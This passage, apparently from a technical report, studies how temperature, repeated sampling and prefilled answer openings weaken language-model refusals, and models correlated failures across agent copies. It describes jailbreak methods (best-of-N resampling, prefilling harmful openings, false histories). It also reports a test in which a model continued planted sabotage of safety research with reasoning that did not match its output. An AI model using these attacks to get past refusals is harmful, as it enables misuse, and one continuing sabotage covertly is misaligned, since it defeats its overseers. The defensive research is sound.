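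*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that raising the attacked model's temperature did not consistently raise or lower the success rate of attacks. The study ran four published attack methods against five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as judges. Raising the attacked model's temperature from 0 to 1 when re-testing the attacks changed the success rate by at most 18 percentage points in either direction. The judge's temperature had a much larger effect. When an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave ten harmful verdicts in a row, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%.

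The choice of requests explains much of this disagreement. Attack methods search for prompts that already work, so harmful outputs are no longer rare, and the odds formula then gives modest changes in either direction. In models with strong safety training, harmful outputs start out rare, and a higher temperature can only make them more common. The temperature range also matters, because most of these studies stopped at T = 1 and the clearest loss of refusals came above it. Noise from the judges probably explains part of the remaining difference.

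All of these comparisons used open-weight models, most of them small. Monteuuis and colleagues left hosted models out of their attack tests because the tests would probably break the providers' terms of service. The results are therefore weak evidence about models whose providers have fixed the temperature.

### Repeated attempts

The main objection to fixing the temperature is that it does not limit repetition. Someone who wants a harmful answer can send the same request again and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a harm with a probability of 1% at T = 1, the odds formula and this one together give:

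| Temperature | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get a harmful output at T = 1 and about 9,800 at T = 0.5. Fixing the temperature at a low value would make attacks much harder, but the providers fixed it at 1.

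Real requests vary more in their chance of producing a harmful answer than the formula assumes. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B up to 1,000 times each. At T = 1, a single attempt produced a harmful answer to 12% of the requests. If every request had a 12% chance, ten attempts would have produced at least one harmful answer to 72% of them, but the measured figure was 31%. Some requests succeed often and others almost never, and repeating a request makes no difference if its chance of success is zero. After 1,000 attempts, the figure was 71% at T = 1 and 61% at T = 0.7.

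Greedy decoding did no better on a single attempt, giving harmful answers to 16% of the requests. Across all the experiments by Beyer and colleagues, greedy answers and single samples did not differ significantly. Human checkers agreed with only 54 to 59% of the judge's harmful verdicts in the samples they reviewed, so the true rates are probably lower. Even so, temperature makes little difference to the result of one attempt and a larger difference over a thousand attempts.

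Greedy decoding makes repeating the same request almost useless, because the model keeps returning nearly the same text. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, found that raising the temperature from zero was enough to increase success over 25 attempts on open models. But an attacker can also get variety by changing the request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent 159 harmful requests to leading models of the time, up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes to the text. Across the text models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced success by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

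Hughes and colleagues also re-sent the altered requests that had worked. At T = 0, some nearly always succeeded again and the rest nearly always failed, as the odds formula predicts, because greedy decoding moves the probability of a harmful output to 1 if it was already likely and to 0 if it was not.

Later work supports the finding that temperature is a minor factor once the wording varies. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose tests included the same method, found that the temperature used during the search for working prompts had no systematic effect on models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, though higher temperatures raised success by up to 18 points on the model with 70 billion. They also sent harmless prompts to Anthropic's API ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. Fixing the temperature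 at zero on a hosted model would therefore still leave some variation for an attacker to exploit.

The provider can also limit attempts and watch for repetition. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack by Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so a limit of 100 would have prevented nearly half of the successes. A fixed temperature makes such a limit more effective, because a harmful output that takes 100 attempts on average at T = 1 would take only 11 if customers could choose T = 2.

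Limits on repeated attempts do little about borderline requests. Larsen found that a model fully complied at least once in 20 samples for about 13% of all combinations of model and request. In the median case among these, an attacker could expect to succeed within two attempts. A provider can hardly treat a second attempt as suspicious, because ordinary users often ask for a new answer. An attacker can also spread attempts across accounts, so a provider has to combine a limit with a way to recognise similar requests.

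Howard and colleagues offer a way to protect refusals without fixing the temperature. The server first generates a few tokens by greedy decoding. If they look like the start of a refusal, it completes and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards them and samples an answer at the customer's chosen temperature. At T = 2, the share of refusals that survived rose from 91.9% to 98.3% with this method. It added only 2 to 4% to the typical response time for prompts the model answers.

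The method also makes repeating a prompt less effective, because a refused prompt gets the same refusal each time. The share of refused prompts that were answered at least once in ten samples fell from 14.5–38% to 1.5–12%, depending on the model. The method does not help when the greedy answer is itself harmful, and an attacker can still alter the request. But for providers worried about high temperatures, it is a more precise remedy than removing the temperature setting for everyone.

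When a deployer's agents handle a million similar requests, the model has a million chances to cause harm even though the deployer intends none, and limiting repeated requests would only stop the agents from working. If each request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful act at T = 1, the deployer can expect 10,000 harmful acts at that temperature, about 100 at T = 0.5 and 91,000 at T = 2. These figures leave aside whether the harmful acts happen together. A low temperature is far more useful against this unintended harm than against a determined attacker.

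## How a single fixed setting changes whether copies fail together

A deployer who expects 100 harmful acts from a million requests also needs to know whether they will be scattered over the year or happen on the same afternoon. A small model shows what determines this and how much a provider can change it by fixing the temperature.

### The correlation between two copies

Suppose many copies of one model receive the same input X. X includes everything the model reads before it acts: the deployer's instructions, the user's request and any documents. Each copy then acts harmfully with probability p_X. The copies draw their random numbers separately, so given X, one copy's choice doesn't affect another's. Monteuuis and colleagues use the same set-up to describe repeated attacks.

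Some inputs are more dangerous than others, so p_X varies. Its average over all inputs, m, is the harmful-output rate. For a given input, the chance that two copies both act harmfully is p_X × p_X, which averages E[p_X²] over all inputs. If the copies had nothing in common, the chance would be only m². The difference is the covariance between the two copies, and it equals the variance of p_X:

E[p_X²] − m² = Var(p_X)

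To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide it by the variance of a single copy's behaviour. An event that either happens or doesn't, with probability m, has variance m(1 − m). The correlation between two copies is therefore:

ρ = Var(p_X) / (m(1 − m))

If every input is equally dangerous, the variance is zero and so is the correlation, however high the danger. The correlation ρ rises as harm concentrates on particular inputs. If one copy acts harmfully, the chance that a second copy does too is m + ρ(1 − m).

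Under greedy decoding, each input always produces the harmful act or always produces the safe one, so p_X is always 0 or 1. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so E[p_X²] equals m, and the variance is m − m², or m(1 − m). The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so the correlation is 1. This means that seeing what one copy does on an input is enough to predict what all the others will do on it.

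### A worked example

Suppose 90% of inputs are ordinary and have a 1% chance of harm at T = 1, while the other 10% are dangerous and have a 60% chance. The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.069. The average of the squared chances is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.0361. Subtracting 0.069² leaves a variance of 0.0313, and dividing that by 0.069 × 0.931 gives a correlation of 0.49 between copies' failures. The odds formula gives the probabilities at other temperatures.

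| Temperature | Harm on an ordinary input | Harm on a dangerous input | Mean rate | Correlation | Chance of harm from a second copy if the first acts harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 69% | 6.9% | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 6.9% | 0.49 | 52% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 55% | 13.7% | 0.16 | 28% |

A safety test that reports only the mean rate would show no difference between T = 0.5 and T = 1, even though the copies are noticeably more correlated at T = 0.5. Low correlation should not be a goal in itself. Copies at T = 2, in the last row, are the least correlated mainly because they have started to fail on ordinary inputs too, and the mean rate has doubled.

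Suppose 1,000 copies of the agent that tidies shared drives each work for a different company, and all read the same notice from a software supplier. The notice has a 10% chance of being a dangerous input.

| Number of copies that act harmfully | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 19% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| More than half | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
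| All 1,000 | 10% | practically none | practically none | practically none |

Randomness changes the first and last rows but not the middle one. At T = 1, about 600 companies lose a folder after a dangerous notice, compared with 1,000 under greedy decoding. After an ordinary notice, about ten lose one, compared with none.

The kind of harm determines which row matters. If every agent holds the same secret and one leak is enough to expose it, greedy decoding is far safer, because the chance of exposure is 10%, compared with near certainty under random sampling. If every company keeps a copy of the same record and one surviving copy is enough to restore it, random sampling almost guarantees that the record survives. Random sampling does little for an insurer that has to pay for every lost folder, because 600 simultaneous claims may be as unaffordable as 1,000.

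The result also depends on whether the dangerous inputs' chance of harm at T = 1 is above or below 50%. If it is 40% instead of 60%, greedy decoding always picks the safe action, so there are no failures and the correlation is undefined. With the same inputs, sampling at T = 1 gives a mean failure rate of 4.9% and a correlation of 0.29, and a dangerous notice causes about 400 failures.

### What a provider changes by fixing the setting

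Copies that read the same input can behave differently because they draw different random numbers or because their deployers chose different settings. Fixing the temperature removes the differences due to settings, but it removes those due to random draws only if the provider fixes it at zero. Anthropic fixed the temperature of its models at 1, so the random differences remain.

Variation between deployers may have done less to stop copies failing together than one might expect. Suppose half the deployers in the example use greedy decoding and the other half use T = 1, the two ends of Claude's old range. Two copies picked at random have a correlation of 0.74, and about 800 of the 1,000 fail on a dangerous notice. When everyone uses T = 1, the correlation is 0.49. In this example, fixing the temperature at the top of the old range makes the copies behave less alike, even though it made their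 settings uniform.

The two correlations are closer with OpenAI's wider temperature range. If half the deployers use T = 0 and half use T = 2, the correlation is 0.46, slightly below the 0.49 for a uniform T = 1, but the mean rate is 11.9% instead of 6.9%.

Mixing temperatures gives little protection in this example because, in a choice between two tokens, no temperature can move a probability across 50%, so most copies fail on the dangerous notice whatever temperature their deployers choose. This limit does not necessarily apply to complete answers, and the search by Lin and colleagues suggests that different settings can fail on different inputs. If that also holds for the ordinary behaviour of agents, a mixture of settings would give more protection than it does in this example, and more protection would be lost when a provider fixes one setting.

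Neither a fixed setting nor a free choice removes the common cause, which is that copies with the same weights meet similar inputs.

### When copies receive different inputs

If each of the 1,000 agents reads its own separately drawn notice, their failures are uncorrelated even under greedy decoding. Random sampling could not achieve this when all the agents read the same notice. About 100 agents would fail at T = 0, nearly always between 80 and 120, and about 69 would fail at T = 1. These mean rates are the same as before, but a day on which more than half the agents fail is now practically impossible.

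Real inputs are usually somewhere in between. Two companies may receive different notices written by the same supplier, so a dangerous notice at one makes a dangerous notice at the other more likely. The correlation between copies is then ρ multiplied by the correlation between their values of p_X. If the latter is 0.5, the copies have a correlation of 0.5 under greedy decoding and 0.24 at T = 1. An attacker who plants the same text where many agents will read it raises the correlation towards its value for a shared input.

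The deployer's instructions are part of X too, so deployers can still make their agents differ after the provider has fixed the temperature. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) compared five things a user can change about an agent: the information it receives, its reasoning, how strongly the prompt asks it to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. Over 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks, the information had the largest effect on the score, ahead of the time limit and the model's size. Asking the agent to check its work barely changed how it checked it. Deployers may therefore gain some independence by giving their agents different background information, but probably not by just adding different reminders to be careful.

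Small changes in an agent's environment can also change p_X a lot. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models caused collateral damage in 1.5% of runs on the plain version of a set of tasks, and in 25.2% when the environment contained a boundary that the agents could wrongly write across. These rates are averages over models and tasks, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that a large gap between ordinary and dangerous inputs is realistic.

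Varying the prompts can lower the correlation ρ between copies, but not below the part that comes from mistakes the model makes under every prompt. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a limit on how much information many agents sharing a base model can extract from one source. A group of n equally correlated copies is worth only n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At the correlation of 0.49 in the example, 1,000 copies voting on whether a notice is safe would be worth about two independent voters.

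### Evidence from repeated runs of one agent

No published study appears to have measured how strongly harmful actions correlate across copies before and after a provider changed its API, so the effect of the 2026 restrictions on joint failure is unknown. The closest evidence comes from experiments that ran the same agent on the same task many times, most of which measured task success rather than harm.

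Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured almost exactly the quantity derived above. Their intraclass correlation is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance, which equals Var(p_X) / (m(1 − m)) when answers are either right or wrong. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a test of research and tool use. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

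GPT-5 got 38% of its attempts at those easiest questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.77, if one copy gets a question wrong, a second copy has about an 86% chance of also getting it wrong. Copies of more capable models were not always more correlated with each other. On 50 questions about finding and combining facts, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o with search, but its correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

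Coding agents also fail partly together and partly separately. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 software repair tasks, using three models and two programs for running them as agents. One agent, based on DeepSWE-preview at T = 1, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If its attempts had been independent, all five would have failed on 12% of tasks. If they had always succeeded or failed together, all five would have failed on 66%. The measured figure was 47%, so random sampling did let the agent solve some tasks that it failed on other attempts, but far fewer than independence would predict.

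In the same experiment, greedy decoding could fall far short of its theoretical correlation of 1. One agent using Devstral-2 through Mistral's hosted API solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt at T = 0, but solved 60.3% at least once in five attempts. If the runs had been identical, the two figures would have been equal. Two greedy runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run went on to break the program, while the second repaired it.

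Small rounding differences on the server have many chances to grow during a long task, so the correlation of 1 is better treated as an upper limit for busy servers. It should be most accurate for short decisions in which one option is clearly ahead. Temperature zero can also reduce ability. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at T = 1 and 20.4% at T = 0 in one of the two set-ups, so a provider that chose greedy decoding for predictability might get failures that are both more frequent and more correlated.

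At the other end, randomness at T = 1 affects wording much more than actions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The sequences of tools the agents used scored 0.87 for similarity, where 1 means identical, and the details they entered into those tools scored 0.69. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Vague requests produced more variety, with scores of 0.79 and 0.52. The tasks were short and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result suggests that agents fixed at T = 1 act less independently of one another than the differences in their text would imply.

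Larsen directly compares refusals across temperatures. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at T = 1. One copy's decision therefore predicts another's very well under greedy decoding and still well at T = 1. However, the model refused most of the requests, and agreement is easy to reach when nearly every answer is the same.

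*BARC-Bench* (2026) gives more direct evidence about harmful actions by current agents. It gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro five attempts at each of 110 tasks in which a harmless request could have risky consequences. It compared the share of tasks with at least one safe attempt to the share in which all five were safe. If the attempts were perfectly correlated, the two shares would be equal, but agents that were safe on one attempt were not reliably safe on all five. The comparison did not vary the temperature, so it cannot show how much of the inconsistency came from sampling.

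To measure the effect of a provider's restriction, researchers would have to change the setting and hold everything else constant. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), whose design they could adapt, deliberately varied how far two cooperating agents shared a model over 18,000 preregistered missions, so that differences in joint failure could be traced to the sharing. An equivalent study of API settings would give many copies identical inputs, both at a fixed temperature and at the mixture of temperatures that deployers used to choose. Because Anthropic's restrictions apply only to new models, simply comparing an old model with its successor would confuse the effect of the setting with that of the new weights.

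### Errors shared across different models

Deployers can't completely avoid shared errors by using different companies' models, because shared weights are not the only common cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

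In the same study's simulation, employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would have received none. Some of this agreement is presumably justified, because competent judges should reject the same unsuitable applicants.

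Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that one model's outputs remained similar even when the temperature, top-p or prompt changed. This is further reason to doubt that letting deployers choose settings ever provided much protection.

Different-looking text also does not prove that two models fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, with five samples per question. They scored how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more than chance. The score barely varied with how much the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts differed in meaning. It was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. A better predictor was how differently the models put their text together,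 measured by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. On that measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Choosing models this way might therefore halve the agreement beyond chance, but the finding is an association, and even the most different pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance.

All such figures depend on how independence is defined. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that measured sameness can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline or a different set of models and questions. Hard questions are a large part of the problem, because many models would get them wrong even if they had nothing else in common.

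The formula for copies has the same weakness. If the worked example contained only dangerous inputs, p_X would always be 60% and the correlation at T = 1 would be zero, even though about 600 of the 1,000 copies would still fail on every notice. A published correlation therefore means little without the mean rate and a description of the inputs.

### Test once for everyone, or fail everywhere at once

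Uniform behaviour is an advantage in testing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that two agents with the same accuracy can need very different treatment. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, engineers can find those tasks and either fix the failures or avoid giving the agent those tasks, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. Aviation regulators require critical flight software to behave deterministically for similar reasons.

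In the worked example, greedy decoding would expose a dangerous input in a single test run. At T = 1, the same input would have a 40% chance of passing one run and a 1% chance of passing all of five runs. A tester would need about 300 runs of an ordinary input for a 95% chance of seeing one of its rare failures. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per request under greedy decoding and more than three at T = 1. Once the provider finds a fault, it can correct the model for every customer, but deployers who choose their own settings would each have to check that the correction works with those settings.

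The opposing view is that a provider can test only a small fraction of the inputs its customers will send. If it misses a dangerous one, uniform copies all fail on that input before anyone has made a correction. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* argues for testing groups of models together, citing the 2010 flash crash, in which trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

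Uniformity also prevents deployers from using disagreement between copies as a warning sign. If three copies at T = 1 consider a dangerous notice, there is a 72% chance that they will not all choose the same action, and a deployer could have the system stop and ask a person whenever that happens. Three greedy copies would all choose the deletion. Disagreement is not a complete safeguard even at T = 1, since all three copies would still choose the harmful act about 22% of the time. Independent development doesn't guarantee disagreement either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

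Uniform behavior is easiest to justify when faults show up in testing and their damage is reversible, as with a badly formatted report. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can delete files or move money, because correcting every copy an hour later does not undo what the copies did in that hour. Fixing the temperature at 1 is a reasonable compromise, because the provider can test at the setting customers use and the copies can still sometimes give different answers.

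A safety test that runs each input several times gives an estimate of p_X for every input, so the provider can calculate the correlation from the same data as the mean rate. With few runs per input, chance makes the inputs look more different than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

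## Why writing the start of the model's answer weakens refusals, and what blocking it does

Prefilling replaces the first few tokens of the model's answer with the customer's text, whereas temperature changes the odds of every token the model draws. The first tokens largely determine whether the model refuses, because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins and has much less effect on what follows.

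### How training comes to depend on the first words

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. For a request x and a harmful answer h made of the tokens h_1, h_2, h_3 and so on:

P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(h_2 | x, h_1) × P(h_3 | x, h_1, h_2) × …

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it, so training can make a harmful answer very rare by suppressing only its first token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, where the first token has probability 0 but the rest of the answer has probability 1 once that token is in place. Such a model never gives the harmful answer by itself, but it always completes the answer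 if a customer supplies the first token. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

They trace it to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises answers that the model writes itself, has a similar gap. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises the text that follows one.

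Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of an answer matters, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Base Llama answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers prefilled the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For base Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Even a model without safety training mostly stays harmless once its answer starts with a refusal, so safety training can get good test results just by teaching a model to start that way.

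They then checked whether real safety training takes this shortcut, by comparing the safety-trained models with their base versions one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ:

KL = Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i / b_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the safety-trained model gives token i, and b_i is the base model's. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful first token from 60% to 0.1%. With all other tokens counted as one outcome, the divergence is 0.91. If the probability of a later token drops only from 60% to 58%, the divergence there is 0.0008. Both pairs of models differed far more in the first few tokens of harmful answers to the 330 requests than in later tokens.

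In a direct test, the safety-trained Llama continued from the first tokens of a harmful answer that it had been given. It produced harmful output more than half the time, up from near zero.

| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained Llama-2-7B | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| The same model after extra training to recover | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

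The model's rate of 57% was not far from the base version's 68.6%, so the supplied words had undone most of the effect of its safety training. Five tokens were enough to cause most of this change, so a provider that wanted to keep prefilling for harmless uses could not make it safe just by limiting its length. It would have to restrict which words customers may supply.

### The rate of harm and the correlation between copies

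A simplified calculation shows how prefilling can raise the rate of harmful answers. Let q be the chance that the model opens with something other than a refusal, and c the chance that harm follows such an opening. If answers that open with a refusal stay harmless, the rate of harmful answers is q × c. With q at 0.1% and c at 95%, the model answers harmfully about once in 1,050 attempts. A customer who prefills an opening that isn't a refusal sets q to 1. If harm follows that opening about as often as it follows the model's own non-refusal openings, the rate rises to about 95%. Limits on repeated requests then offer little protection, because the attacker usually needs only one request.

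A prefilled opening is part of the input, so it makes every copy of the model that receives it more likely to act harmfully. For example, if 1,000 copies get the same request, about one acts harmfully without the opening and about 950 do with it. If one request in ten carries the opening, the correlation between copies is 0.94. Without prefilling, the correlation in this example would be zero because every input would be equally dangerous.

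An outsider can't normally write the start of answers from another company's agents. If many agents failed to refuse at once, the cause would more likely be a deployer who puts the same prefilled words into every request. If those words are meant to prevent unwanted refusals, they also weaken the refusals the deployer wants, in all its agents at once. Attackers can cause the same problem more slowly by sharing an opening that works, since it should work about equally well for everyone who sends it with the same request.

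Blocking prefilling stops customers from writing the start of the model's answer, but doesn't change the weights, logits or sampling. Customers who never used prefilling therefore get the same answers as before, whereas retraining the model could change them.

### Training a model to stop partway

To lower c, Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They wrote 256 examples for this. In half the training draws, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and in the other half it came immediately. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the answers the model already gave, to preserve its normal behaviour. After this training, the rates of harmful answers with prefilled openings fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The drop also shows that the judge was not simply counting the prefilled words as harm.

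Retraining slightly reduced the quality of Llama's general answers, lowering its win rate against an older model from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training also helped against attacks without prefilling. The success rate of an attack that varied temperature, top-k and top-p fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the 330 requests, and from 84.3% to 1.0% on a second set. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism, because random sampling can replace the opening of a refusal just as a customer's prefill can. Howard and colleagues' samples at T = 2, which often departed from the refusal opening within four tokens, fit that explanation. Limits on sampling settings are therefore less necessary for a model that can recover from a bad start.

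The effect may be smaller under other conditions, because the test closely resembled the training. The test supplied at most 40 tokens, well within the 100 that the model had trained on, and its interruptions were similar to those in the training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about longer openings or a much larger model. Attacks that search for text to add to the request still succeeded on 18.4% of the 330 requests, down from 36.5%.

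Later work found that the depth of safety training can vary considerably with the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The models trained with the staged method also resisted prefilling better.

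A model's internal state may still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones long after the model has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers were much easier to tell apart at the marker than at the last word of the answer, and increasingly so as the answer grew longer. This suggests that a prefilled opening suppresses the refusal more than it suppresses the internal signal of harm. Without banning prefilling, a provider could check for this signal while the model writes and stop the answer if it is strong.

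### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's release note for Opus 4.6 gave no reason for ending prefilling. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests, calls unfinished answers supplied by customers a "significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Anthropic attributes the removal to a change in its API and doesn't say that misuse was the motive, but the two statements appear side by side, so it is reasonable to suspect a connection.

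The card distinguishes this kind of prefilling, which Anthropic calls partial-turn, from full-turn prefilling, which remains possible. In full-turn prefilling, the customer sends a false history in which the model has already cooperated with misuse and asks it to continue. Anthropic considers partial-turn prefilling the more powerful of the two. A likely reason is that after a false history the model still writes the first token of its new answer, so it can still open with a refusal. The history can make a refusal less likely but can't rule it out. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 still vulnerable to false histories, though less so than other models.

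If Opus 4.6 gets a better misuse score than an older model, the difference may come partly from the API's ban on prefilling. Anthropic's automated auditor, a model that probes the one under test, could still prefill unfinished answers. But for Opus 4.6, Anthropic told the scoring model that behaviour after such a prefill offered no opportunity for real misuse and should not count towards many of the scores. Anthropic also instructed the auditor to use more full-turn prefilling with every model.

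Newer models have not steadily become more resistant to prefilling. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to both prefilling and harmful system prompts. A larger regression appeared in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 is on general sale with extra safeguards, while only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. In about 2,900 automated investigations, Mythos 5 was roughly as susceptible to false histories as Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model.

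The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar weakness when it tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 as an agent doing AI safety research. The model never sabotaged the research when it started from a clean history. When the history already contained sabotage, presented as the model's own, Mythos 5 actively continued it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Among the continued cases where the supplied history included reasoning, the model's reasoning did not match its output 69% of the time, which the institute took as a sign of covert behaviour. Anthropic did not consider the problem fully novel or actively dangerous.

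The institute pointed out two serious limits of its tests. Real deployments may never produce such histories, and all the models could tell the tests from real use when asked. But it also warned that prefilling might let one misaligned copy spread its behaviour to others, which would be a form of correlated failure. When agents take over one another's work, the next copy reads a history that the last one wrote. If the 14% rate held, about 140 of 1,000 copies that took over a sabotaged project would continue the sabotage, compared with 10 to 20 of 1,000 copies of the other models. Banning customers' prefills would not prevent this, because customers don't write these histories.

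Another of Anthropic's tests incidentally shows copies of a model failing on the same inputs. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files, cut them off just before that point, and let several models continue. In earlier experiments of this kind, a model was more likely to act destructively when the session had originally been its own. Anthropic calls this a selection effect and averages over sessions from different models to reduce it. The same effect is a correlation between copies of one model, since another copy is more likely to do damage where one already has.

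### What customers can still do

If a provider no longer lets customers prefill part of the model's answer, they can still use the system prompt to ask for a particular kind of opening. But the model generates the first token itself, so its refusal training applies.

Structured outputs keep more of the risk of prefilling, because a strict format may leave little room for an ordinary refusal. Including a free-text field lets the model decline within the format. A provider could go further and let the model refuse outside it.

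Fine-tuning, which some providers offer, can change how a model starts its answer without prefilling. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful-output rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The training changed the first few tokens most. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens, the rate after a full run on harmful examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and the model still learned ordinary tasks about as well as without the penalty. A provider that blocks prefilling but sells fine-tuning has good reason to add a similar constraint.

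### Checks on the history and the end of forced tool use

Anthropic has since added a rule that makes some false histories harder to use. When Opus 5.5 thinks, the API returns a record of its reasoning, called a thinking block, which the customer sends back with the next message. The API then checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced the block. Customers who want to change the instructions mid-conversation must add a new system message and leave the old one unchanged. According to Anthropic, a failed check may or may not produce an error, and the check runs on its own API and on only some cloud platforms.

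Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the rule is meant to protect against distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output. The rule covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only new API accounts on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), relays Anthropic's figures on the value of reasoning as training data. A model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a software repair test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

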